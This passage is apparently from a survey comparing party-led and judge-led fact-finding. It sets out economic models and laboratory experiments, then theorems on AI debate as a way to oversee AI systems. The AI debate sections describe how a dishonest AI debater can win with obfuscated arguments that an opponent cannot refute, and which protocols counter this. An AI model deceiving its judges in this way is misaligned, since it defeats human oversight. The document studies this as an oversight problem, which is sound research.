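| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

A court with direct access to all the evidence would be right 85 percent of the time, so even the best of these procedures closes only a small part of the gap. With another set of possible questions, which more often make witnesses look dishonest, the court is right 76.0 percent of the time under cross-examination with redirect. That is slightly worse than with no questioning, because the plaintiff searches less. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a court should allow either no questioning or both cross-examination and redirect, and that questions from the judge can replace redirect.

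Their model assumes that the court understands how each lawyer chose the questions. It also leaves out the cost of preparing them, which could be considerable.

### Spending that cancels out

The economist Gordon Tullock criticised the adversarial procedure for its expense. According to Emons and Fluet, he argued that it duplicates effort and produces too much misleading information. Each side spends money largely to offset what the other side spends.

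Parisi models this as a contest in which each party's share of the disputed sum equals its share of the total spending. Suppose a pesticide maker and a group of residents are fighting over €1 million. If they spend €100,000 each, either can gain by spending more. They stop at €250,000 each, because another euro of spending would then bring in less than a euro. Each still gets half of the disputed sum, as it would have if neither had spent anything, but together they have spent €500,000.

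The waste grows with the number of rivals. If *N* parties compete for the same sum, together they spend (*N* − 1)/*N* of its value, which is two thirds for three parties and 80 percent for five. Parties that sue jointly don't add to spending in this way, and they may spend less if each leaves the work to the others.

A more active judge reduces the waste. If the judge's own inquiries determine 40 percent of the outcome, the maker and the residents compete for only €600,000, so their total spending falls from €500,000 to €300,000. Closer scrutiny of the parties' evidence also reduces spending, because the judge is more likely to discard evidence they paid for.

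Whether this spending is wasted depends on whether the truth affects what it buys. In Parisi's contest, a euro buys the same influence for either side, so equal spending cancels out. In the field-trial example, the parties spend 24 on a dispute worth 64, but evidence is cheaper for the side that the truth favours. Their spending brings a naive regulator to the right estimate and removes a moderate bias.

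Parisi allows for such benefits when he asks how much weight a legal system should give to the parties' evidence. One party's gain from winning is the other's loss, but society gains if their evidence leads to a more accurate decision, and their efforts often expose flaws in each other's case. He finds that the best system usually combines the parties' evidence with the court's own investigation. It should rely more on the parties in socially important cases, and less where litigation is expensive for them or the court is good at investigating. This assumes that judges try to serve society. In a 1988 debate with Tullock, Posner defended the adversarial procedure partly because it leaves decisions about a case to the people who stand to gain or lose from it, while the inquisitorial procedure gives more power to judges.

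Limited wealth can reduce the waste but distort the result. Deffains and Demougin have studied spending under such limits. Suppose the residents in Parisi's contest can afford only €40,000. The maker's best response is to spend €160,000, so total spending falls from €500,000 to €200,000. But the maker now gets 80 percent of the disputed sum instead of half, whatever the merits of the case.

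## Laboratory comparisons of party-led and judge-led fact-finding

In most of the models so far, a party with evidence decides whether to show it. At a real hearing, the party's opponent can also ask about the evidence, but needs some idea of what to ask. For example, residents who don't know that a pesticide maker abandoned a trial on earthworms are unlikely to ask about earthworms.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) tested in the laboratory how much this matters. They varied what each party knows about the other's secrets, which they call the information structure. Information is private when a party knows facts that its opponent knows nothing about, and correlated when the opponent has some clue to them, as when a former employee tells the residents that a trial on soil animals went badly.

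### A clue to what the other side is hiding

In the experiment, a referee had to divide a sum of money between two parties. One, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and held information that would discredit him. In the party-led version, the two parties developed and presented all the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the judge-led version, the referee controlled the whole inquiry, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

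When the information was private, the judge-led procedure brought out more of the hidden facts and led to more accurate decisions. The party-led procedure did better on both measures when the experimenters gave "Mr. Right" a clue to what his opponent was hiding.

An invented example shows how a clue can reverse the ranking. Suppose a hearing on a pesticide could cover 12 topics, and the party that ought to lose is hiding a decisive fact about one of them. Everyone must answer questions truthfully, but nobody volunteers anything, and there is time for eight questions, each on one topic. A regulator that asks all eight finds the fact two thirds of the time. If the parties ask the questions instead, they get four each. The party in the wrong spends its four on topics it knows are harmless, so its opponent has only four questions to find the fact and succeeds one third of the time. But if the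 opponent has a clue that narrows the search to four topics, it always finds the fact, while the regulator, without the clue, still finds it two thirds of the time.

This fits the theory of competing advocates. Milgrom and Roberts's proof requires an opponent who already has the damaging evidence, and Lipman and Seppi's requires one who can refute a false claim. Opposed interests give a party a reason to expose the other side, but the party must also know where to find the evidence.

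The regulator in the example loses only because it never receives the clue, and real judge-led procedures have ways of passing clues on. According to Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, a continental judge typically receives a file summarising what the witnesses know, because nobody can question a witness usefully without some idea of the case. The parties can also ask their own questions once the judge has finished. Such a judge would have many of the clues that only Mr. Right had in the experiment, so the advantage of party-led procedure under correlated information may be smaller in a real court than in the laboratory.

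The experimenters also gave Mr. Wrong his secret and Mr. Right his clue, so their results concern how hidden facts are revealed and don't address whether anyone would have looked for them.

### When the decisive fact stays hidden

Sometimes questioning does not bring out the decisive fact, and the referee has to decide without it. According to Shin's theorem, party-led procedure has an advantage in exactly these cases, because the decision-maker can hold silence against the better-informed party. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, examined such trials from the same experiment. The referees did not reason as Shin's arbitrator does, and the judge-led decisions were more accurate.

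Referees in the party-led version were also more inclined to split the money equally, as one would expect from people who draw no conclusion from silence. In the simplified version of Shin's model, 30 of the 40 pesticides for which nobody showed proof were harmful. If the regulator had to divide a disputed sum in those cases, giving the residents three quarters would produce an average squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for an equal split.

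The equal splits only loosely support Dewatripont and Tirole's model, which also leads to moderate decisions under advocacy. In their model, the decision-maker makes a moderate decision when both advocates have found good evidence and their findings cancel out, whereas these referees split the money when the decisive fact was missing.

The result fits less well with Shin's premise about inference. It agrees with the one-sender disclosure experiments, in which receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. But the comparison covers only trials in which the information was not revealed, and the procedure affects which trials those are. If party-led questioning exposes the easy secrets, the remaining cases may be unusually hard.

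### Two experts who disagree

Theoretical predictions are even worse for opposed experts who can say anything without penalty. If one always wants approval and the other always wants rejection, their statements should be worthless. But in *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found experimentally that competition between two experts led them to make truthful statements and helped the subjects who listened to them make better decisions.

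The finding undermines the assumption that people lie whenever it pays. Farina and colleagues' deception-averse senders, who gave up money to avoid misleading anyone, are further evidence against it. But improving on a subject's unaided judgement is a weak test. The case for advocates over a neutral investigator requires two opposed experts to do better than one expert with nothing to gain. Professional witnesses with large fees at stake might also be less scrupulous than people in a laboratory.

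### Who searches harder

A much older experiment, Lind, Thibaut and Walker's *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), let the parties search for evidence. In it, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a criminal case. Two friends who gambled together had quarrelled in a tavern. One knocked the other down, and the man on the floor stabbed him with a piece of glass. The question was whether the stabbing was self-defence.

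Each student had five chances to buy facts about the case. The facts cost points, which were worth money to the students, and each further fact cost more than the last. Half of the students were partisans, whose earnings depended partly on a verdict for their client. The other half were to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their earnings did not depend on who won. The experimenters also controlled what the students found, so that 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts favoured a student's side. (For students working for the court, this meant the side opposing the partisan, or an arbitrarily chosen side if the other attorney worked for the court too.)

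| Facts that favoured the student's side | Average number bought by partisans | Average number bought by students working for the court |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Partisans searched harder than neutral attorneys only when the evidence was going against them. This partly supports Kim's finding that advocates work harder than a judge who investigates alone. The experiment also casts doubt on the premise that a neutral investigator needs a reward to do any work, since the students who worked for the court each paid for more than 20 facts.

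How serious that doubt is depends on what those students expected to earn. In *Procedural Justice*, a review of the 1975 book that collected Thibaut and Walker's experiments, Diamond and Zeisel write that these students expected a reward for helping the judge. That would amount to paying for the quality of evidence, which Dewatripont and Tirole assume is impossible. Students' diligence during an hour with an experimenter is also weak evidence of how hard a salaried official with a heavy workload would work.

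Diamond and Zeisel similarly argue that a public defender with many clients may respond to bad early evidence by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a case with better prospects. The student partisans could not do this because they had only one case.

In *Information gatekeepers*, a more recent experiment on costly search, opposed parties decided how much information to sample. They sampled more when their own cost was low and when their opponent's was high, as theory predicted, and showed little sign of learning over 40 rounds. The effect of the opponent's cost fits the argument of Kartik, Lee and Suen that one party's search discourages the other's. This is a reason to expect a second advocate to help less than models with fixed evidence predict.

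### What reaches the judge

After buying their facts, the law students chose which to pass on. The partisans held back almost everything that hurt their client, while the students working for the court passed on nearly the same mixture they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired students to see what a judge would have received. Each figure in the table is the share of facts favouring one party. In the middle row, that party is the partisan's client.

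| Attorneys | When 50% of the facts found favoured this party | When 25% did | When 75% did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both working for the court | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| One partisan, one working for the court | 60% | 33% | 88% |
| Two opposed partisans | 50% | 36% | 64% |

With two partisans, the evidence shifted towards whichever side had the weaker case, and nearly all of this shift is explained by that side buying more facts. A student with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 were favourable, while a student with the stronger case bought 17, of which about 13 were favourable. If each showed only the favourable ones, the weaker side would supply about 35 percent of what the judge saw, close to the 36 percent in the experiment. If both had bought the same number of facts, the weaker side's share would have been 25 percent.

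This complicates Froeb and Kobayashi's result that a naive jury can reach the right answer. In the simplified version of their model, the regulator estimated the danger to bees correctly because both sides ran the same number of field trials, 12 each. The law students did not search equally, so a judge who merely counted their facts would have overrated the weaker case.

Lind and colleagues saw a benefit in the shift because it corrects for "sampling error", which occurs when the facts that come to light happen not to be typical of all the evidence. Luck alone rarely produces errors this large. If the evidence were evenly balanced and an attorney drew 20 facts at random, five or fewer would favour a given side only about 2 percent of the time. The correction would be more valuable if the first investigation was lopsided, for example because the police stopped looking once they had a suspect.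 If the first investigation was sound, the shift only makes a strong case look weaker than it is.

Two partisans also gave the judge no more facts than other pairs did. Every kind of pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts, with no reliable differences. This counts against the old claim that partisan lawyers bring more of the relevant facts before the court.

One result does favour having an opponent. Partisans slanted their presentations slightly less when they believed the other attorney was a partisan too. Lind and colleagues suspected that highly motivated students had wishfully mistaken some damaging facts for helpful ones. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that the students expected a partisan opponent to bring out the damaging facts anyway, and thought these would do less harm if admitted early. If so, the threat of exposure worked much as it does in the economic models. But the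 students worked in separate cubicles, and the opponent they had been told about sometimes did not exist, so nobody could react to what the other side did.

### Does hearing two sides correct a judge's bias?

The same group had earlier tested the claim that party-led procedure protects against a judge who makes up his mind too soon. In the 1972 experiment by Thibaut, Walker and Lind, as Damaska describes it, college students decided a similar tavern case after hearing 50 short statements of fact, half for the defendant and half against. Some students heard all 50 from one speaker, while others heard the two halves from different speakers, labelled prosecution and defence. The experimenters had first led half the students to expect guilt by telling them of other cases in which the violence was mostly unlawful.

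Students who expected guilt were more likely to find the defendant guilty after hearing a single speaker. Among the other students, the number of speakers made no significant difference. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what an obvious partisan tells them but are less skeptical of someone who seems balanced.

Damaska accepts the findings but denies that they concern the search for truth. The evidence was exactly balanced and there was no correct verdict, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. No one in the experiment examined a witness. The students had to take every statement as true, which made the presentations more like closing speeches than evidence. His main objection is that the judges were passive in both versions. In a real judge-led trial, the judge does the questioning, so the experiment left out its defining feature.

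The experiment also can't test Froeb and Kobayashi's explanation of how competition removes bias. In their model, a party decides how much evidence to produce based on what the jury already believes, but both versions of the experiment used the same 50 facts.

Damaska proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime and list every fact a careful viewer could observe. People who had watched the film would then testify, perhaps with a planted liar among them. In some trials a judge would question them, and in others two lawyers would prepare, examine and cross-examine them. The judges, some of them biased from the start, would write down what they thought had happened, and the researchers would compare those findings with the film.

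Damaska's test would compare a weakness of each procedure. A judge who must lead the questioning forms theories early and may listen more readily to answers that confirm them. Lawyers who rehearse their witnesses can alter what they remember, even unintentionally. The test also needs judges skilled at both questioning and deciding, who are rare in countries that separate the two jobs. Student judges have neither skill, and judge-led procedure depends more on these skills.

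### Assigned roles change what people believe

In economic models, an advocate knows what the evidence shows and hides the unfavourable parts. Experiments with assigned roles suggest that advocates also come to believe their own case. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2019), Spamann randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions leaned substantially towards that side. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role skews people's interpretation of the evidence and their beliefs and judgements about the case.

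The random assignment rules out the possibility that people chose the side they already believed in. It also makes the students resemble Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates, who have no stake in the decision until someone hires them. If such people soon believe in their side, Che and Kartik's model implies that they will search harder, because they expect the evidence to persuade the decision-maker. They may also fail to recognise damaging evidence when they find it. A regulator who interprets an advocate's silence as deliberate concealment would then be mistaken.

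### What the public thinks each procedure is for

Thibaut and Walker argued in 1978 that purely scientific disputes call for inquisitorial procedure because the aim is truth, while legal disputes call for adversarial procedure because the aim is justice. On this view, a neutral investigator should determine whether a pesticide is harmful, and an adversarial hearing should decide who pays for ruined crops.

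Sevier (2014), in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, found that people thought the adversarial system produced less truth than the inquisitorial system but more justice. Their opinion of the adversarial system depended heavily on how the dispute ended, but their opinion of the inquisitorial system did not. Three further experiments in Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* suggest that people see some legal cases, such as a murder with an unknown killer, as mostly a matter of truth rather than justice, and that they more readily accept a court's authority when its procedure suits the kind of dispute.

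These results measure opinion, and people can believe a procedure is accurate when it isn't. They are relevant to whether losing parties will accept a decision, a question the economic models mostly leave out.

### Care, settlement and the cost of a trial

Procedure can also affect how many disputes arise and how many settle before trial. In Lausanne, 234 students played a game about medical malpractice based on Parisi's model of litigation as a contest. A doctor first chose whether to pay for care, which cost a random multiple of 10 from 20 to 90 points. Care reduced the chance of harming the patient from 50 to 10 percent. If harm occurred, the two could go to trial over damages of 100 points, and each decided how much to spend. In half the rounds, they could try to settle first.

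The party that spent more won the trial, counting a head start given to the party in the right. This head start represented the judge's own inquiries and was 20 points in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version.

Suppose the doctor was careless. The doctor will never spend more than the 100 points at stake, so a patient with a head start of 20 can be sure of winning by spending 80, for a gain of 20. In equilibrium, the patient expects exactly that gain, and the doctor expects to lose 100 in damages and fees combined. Damages only move points from the doctor to the patient, so their combined loss of 80 is what they spend on the trial, an average of 40 each. With a head start of 70, they spend 30 in total, or 15 each.

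The table compares the model's predictions with what the students did.

| | Adversarial: predicted | Adversarial: observed | Inquisitorial: predicted | Inquisitorial: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per litigant, no chance to settle | 40 | 53.1 | 15 | 40.6 |
| Average spending per litigant, after settlement failed | 40 | 74.6 | 15 | 50.9 |
| Disputes settled | 100% | 51.0% | 100% | 43.5% |
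| Doctors who took care, no chance to settle | 37.5% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 56.0% |
| Doctors who took care, with a chance to settle | 12.5% | 50.2% | 37.5% | 56.8% |

The students spent less in the inquisitorial version, as Parisi's model predicts, but in both versions they spent more than they should have. In the adversarial version without settlement, two average litigants together spent 106 points on a dispute over 100. Tullock may therefore have understated the waste, at least among inexperienced litigants. Spending was higher still after settlement talks failed, perhaps because the failure angered people or because the toughest bargainers remained.

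The one advantage of the adversarial trials' expense was that more disputes settled. The parties save more by avoiding an adversarial trial, so there are more settlements that both would prefer to going to trial. The difference was modest, and was no longer statistically significant once the experimenters controlled for the doctor's care and changes over time.

The evidence on care is weaker than it looks. Without settlement, the model predicts that doctors will take care when it costs less than 42 points in the adversarial version and less than 47 in the inquisitorial one. Because the possible costs were multiples of ten, it predicts the same behaviour in both versions, but the students' behaviour differed significantly. With settlement, the thresholds are 26 and 41 points, so the model predicts a large difference, but the observed difference was small and not significant. Neither difference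 was significant after the experimenters took the cost of care into account.

Careful doctors won more often in the inquisitorial version, but the design nearly guarantees this. The head start always went to the party in the right, which assumes that the judge's inquiries never favor the wrong side. It also cost nothing, whereas a real judge's investigation takes time and money.

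## What the theorems on AI debate guarantee

In the laboratory experiments, as in most of the economic models, the parties knew facts that the judge didn't. The judge in an AI debate may be able to look up every fact, but lacks the time or ability to work out what they imply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose answers people cannot check directly.

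In the debate game, two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, and the systems learn by playing many times against copies of themselves. After training, people can use the answers without holding a debate each time.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but each debater has a reason to steer it towards the other's weakest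 point.

The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Computer scientists have since looked for debate rules, called protocols, that make the hypothesis provably true under stated assumptions.

### Finding a false total in ten rounds

Suppose a debater claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,300, when the true total is 51,200. The judge can look up any number on the list but has time for only one. Under the rules, the debater must state the sum of each half of the list, and the two sums must add up to the claimed total.

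The true sums are 25,000 and 26,200, which add up to 51,200, not 51,300, so at least one of the debater's stated sums must be false. The opponent picks a half with a false sum, say the second, for which the debater claimed 26,300. The debater must now divide 26,300 between that half's two parts, and at least one of the new sums must be false for the same reason.

Each round halves the disputed part of the list, so after ten rounds only one number is left. The debater claims that it is 147, the judge looks it up and finds 47, and the debater loses. If the original total had been true, the debater could have won by stating true sums in every round, because the opponent would have had no false half to pick.

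The judge makes ten additions and looks up one number. A list of a billion numbers would take only 30 rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. There are about 10³⁰ numbers with up to 100 binary digits, far too many to test one by one. But a debater who gives a false count for the whole range must also give a false count for one half of it. After 100 rounds, the judge only has to test whether one number is prime.

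### How much a weak judge can decide

The halving method also works for other computations. A computation can be written as a series of snapshots of the computer's memory, each of which follows from the one before by a fixed rule. The debater states the final snapshot and the one halfway through. If the final snapshot is false, one half of the work must contain a mistake, and the opponent picks that half. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left, which the judge checks. Doubling the length of the computation adds one round, so 100 rounds are enough for a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, as long as the judge can read a snapshot.

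This is roughly why debate can settle every question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An amount of memory or work is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square. Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who does only a polynomial amount of work can get the right answer to any of these questions if both debaters play perfectly. If the judge instead checked a single written proof, they could settle only the questions in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

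The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues describe such results only as analogies and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### The same argument as in disclosure models

The debate about the list has the same structure as Milgrom and Roberts's proof that opposed parties reveal everything. Whenever the judge is about to accept a false total, the opponent gains by picking the half whose claimed subtotal is false.

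| | Disclosure models | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| What stops a party from simply lying | Nobody can forge evidence | The judge checks the last claim |
| Who exposes a false claim | An informed party that wants the truth known | An opponent able to find the false part |
| Why that party does so | The parties have opposed interests | One debater's reward is the other's loss |
| What the judge lacks | Facts | Computing power |

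Much as in Lipman and Seppi's model, the opponent in a debate only has to show that the claimed total is wrong, without having to prove the right one. The judge doesn't have to be skeptical, because it follows fixed rules and infers nothing from silence.

The last row of the table shows the main difference. A pesticide maker can hide an abandoned trial because nobody else has the results, but a debater cannot hide a number that the judge can look up. Debate does not help, however, if the judge cannot check the decisive fact. Irving and colleagues note that debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

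The opponent may be short of computing power too, a problem that Milgrom and Roberts's informed parties never face.

### When the opponent cannot find the flaw

The opponent has to add up the numbers to know which half of the list is false. If it cannot, it has to guess. A dishonest debater can confine the error to one half in every round, and a guessing opponent then reaches the false number in only one debate out of 1,024.

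Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the obfuscated-arguments problem, which arose when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A debater who wants to deny that it has factors can choose a dividing point and claim that no prime factor lies below it and none lies above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent that could always tell which one could also find the factors. They don't expect this example to cause trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. In the physics debates, the dishonest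 side could do much the same by making a series of plausible claims, each about 50 percent likely to be true if its answer was wrong.

The judge cannot simply side with an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say this about any long and correct argument. Spot checks don't help much. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random will miss it 95 percent of the time.

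In economic terms, this is a failure of search. The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model also have to search for evidence, and a large enough reward induces them to do it. But no reward can make an opponent in a debate finish a search that would take more time than it has.

### Writing out every step

One solution is to make mistakes easier to find. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the debater to write out the whole argument. For the list of numbers, this could mean giving the running total after each number. If the final total is wrong, at least one addition must be wrong. The opponent keeps its own running total and points to the first place where the two differ, and the judge checks that one addition. This takes the opponent about 1,000 additions, no more than it would need to find the total itself.

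Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions without revealing how it reached its answers. They prove that if it always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs to do little more work than solving the problem takes. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

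A second theorem allows for people giving different answers to the same question. Suppose a debater is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out as clearly flawed. The debater must also predict what share of people would agree that it is flawed, say three quarters. If the opponent objects, the judge asks human raters, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to the prediction.

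Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that if every probability changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most *K* points. The number of human judgments grows with *K*², so for an argument of a million steps, the method saves human effort only if *K* is far below 1,000. Even at *K* = 1, the published protocol requires the judge to collect about 20 million answers on a disputed judgment. The honest side then wins at least 60 percent of debates, and repeating the debate raises that percentage.

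The debater must also be able to write an argument that people could, with enough time, check line by line, but an AI system may have learned shortcuts that people cannot follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is a problem. Suppose the system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person. The full argument has a million steps, but a debater that explained only the step its opponent challenged would have to write just 2,000. The opponent must then know which of the original 1,000 steps to challenge, so the obfuscation problem returns.

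When the argument is written out in full, the judge has to read very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits. If the argument has about a million steps, the opponent needs 20 bits to point to one of them. Checking that step takes three more, one for its claimed result and one for each of its two inputs, so the judge reads 23 bits.

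No other rules could let the judge read many fewer bits. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, has only about 524,000 positions it might read. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, such a judge will sometimes miss the bit that matters. Choosing positions at random would reduce the number of bits needed by at most about three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The honest debater can force the right result whatever the other side does, but the theorem assumes that both debaters again have unlimited computing power and that the judge checks the chosen step correctly.

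### Winning without finding the flaw

The alternative is to let an honest opponent win even if it cannot find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) sets out such a protocol. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the two then debate that subclaim in the same way. The debate ends with a claim simple enough for a human to check directly.

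Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true, while still holding that one is false. If the prover bets on a true subclaim, the estimate is only 10 points too low. If the prover then divides that subclaim in the same way, the next estimate will be only about one point too low. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it earns very little.

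An honest prover can defeat an estimator that gives true claims low probabilities by betting that the estimates are too low. If nothing proves the prover right earlier, the final human judgment does. The rewards grow each round, so this last win outweighs any earlier losses.

The honest prover's argument must not depend too heavily on any small group of subclaims. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 studies are sound and support it, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be flawed to overturn the conclusion. If 17 of them, chosen at random, were flawed, each study would have a 17/66 (26 percent) chance of being flawed, and the conclusion would certainly be wrong. The probability that the conclusion is wrong can therefore be up to 3.9 times (66/17) the probability that any one study is flawed, but no more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the largest such ratio *ρ* and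 require it to be small. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the claim, one flawed study would overturn it, and *ρ* would be 50.

The 2025 version defined this stability condition in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors corrected the error in July 2026. The condition is needed only for honest provers to win. Without it, a dishonest prover still loses on average, so the protocol rejects some true arguments rather than accepting false ones.

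The guarantee is weaker than for doubly-efficient debate in two ways. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then chooses its best response. The estimator's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on the prover it faces. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers almost all questions correctly, provided that nearly all questions have stable arguments in which the prover can answer every subclaim.

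The requirement that nearly all questions have a stable argument is demanding. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels of subclaims, guaranteeing at least 95 percent correct answers means that only about two questions in a million can lack one. The limit on the estimator's effort also rises eightfold or more with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover can use only a few at a time. These figures come from a worst-case proof, and training might work under easier conditions.

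### Ruling out fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtained a stronger guarantee under the same stability condition. In their protocol, a debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If her opponent, Bob, shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it.

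In the example where Alice cites 66 studies as support, Bob picks one at random. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of them don't support it, so he has at least a 26 percent chance of picking a false subclaim, even without knowing which ones are false. If Alice relied on 50 studies out of 99, his chance could be as low as 2 percent, but he could then win by pointing out how fragile her argument is.

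For other kinds of argument, Bob has to calculate how often to pick each subclaim. He gives each subclaim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, so that

∑ᵢ∈*B* *tᵢ* ≥ 1

for every set *B* of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion. The smallest possible total of all the weights is the argument's "fractional block sensitivity", which is the same *ρ* as before. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by *ρ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false statements form one of the sets *B*. Their combined weight is at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*.

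Over *d* levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer is false. Over 200 runs, each ending in one human judgment, Bob would catch a false answer at least once with 96 percent probability. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments.

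Honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, so each does best by following the protocol honestly whatever the other does. The guarantee also applies to each question separately. Alice must be able to answer the subclaims, Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on them, and the human judge must be right about the final claim.

| Protocol | What an honest opponent must be able to do | True arguments that can win | Guarantee |
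|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Find the false part of any argument | Any in PSPACE | The right answer if both sides play perfectly |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Check a complete written argument | Those written out in steps that people could check | Honesty beats any opponent |
| Prover-estimator debate | Give probabilities that the prover cannot exploit | Stable ones | Right answers to almost all questions, if the prover commits first |
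| Li and colleagues' protocol | Work out how the conclusion depends on the subclaims | Stable ones | Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question |

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if human judgment is treated as a black box. If *ρ* is at least 4 at every step of a three-level argument, a protocol that is right 95 percent of the time needs at least 58 human judgments. This total counts those used by both the judge and the opponent, including the opponent's predictions of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one judgment from the judge, but the opponent has to go through the whole argument.

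The debater who denied that a large number had factors would do badly under these rules. Its argument would be too sensitive if it split the range into many parts, because every part would have to be free of factors. If it instead split the range in two each round, the remaining range would still be too large to check when the rounds ran out.

An honest debater can lose for the same reason, because a long proof in which every step must hold is as fragile as an obfuscated argument. The rules effectively put the burden of proof on whoever makes the argument, so a true but fragile argument loses, just as a safe pesticide does when its maker has no proof. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments all being right.

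### Whether one AI system is enough

For questions with an exact mathematical definition, the judge doesn't need a second debater. Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge who puts random questions to a single untrusted system can settle every problem in PSPACE, the same class that a judge can settle with two debaters. But the judge must know exactly how each step of the computation works, and nobody can describe human judgment that precisely.

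*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with one AI system works for every computation when human judgment is a black box. If the conclusion depends on every one of thousands of judgments, a judge with one system has to check them all, whereas in a debate the opponent does that checking.

Chen and colleagues show that one system is enough if the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong answers. If up to 1 percent of the answers could be wrong without changing the conclusion, a system defending a false one would have to misreport more than 1 percent, and a judge who checked 300 answers at random would catch it about 95 percent of the time. The full protocol is more complicated, because some questions may depend on earlier answers and the system must not be able to adjust its answers to what the judge checks. A single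 check is enough if the black box follows a simple enough algebraic formula, but only against systems with limited computing power.

The single system may want to deceive the judge, so it is still an advocate rather than a neutral investigator. It is like a pesticide maker whose laboratory the regulator audits. Chen and colleagues prefer a single system to debate because debate requires two equally able systems, one of them truthful.

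Li and colleagues point out that Chen's condition is a special case of low sensitivity. Debate therefore avoids obfuscation most easily for conclusions that hold despite some errors, and the judge might not need an opponent for many of these. The overlap is only partial, because Chen's method requires a complete description of the computation at the start, while debaters can build their argument as they go.

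### Judging how much each side could have said

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) is closer to the economic models. Its judge lacks facts, and the true state limits which arguments each side can make, an assumption economists call partial verification. The judge announces in advance which arguments will beat which others and must keep to that rule.

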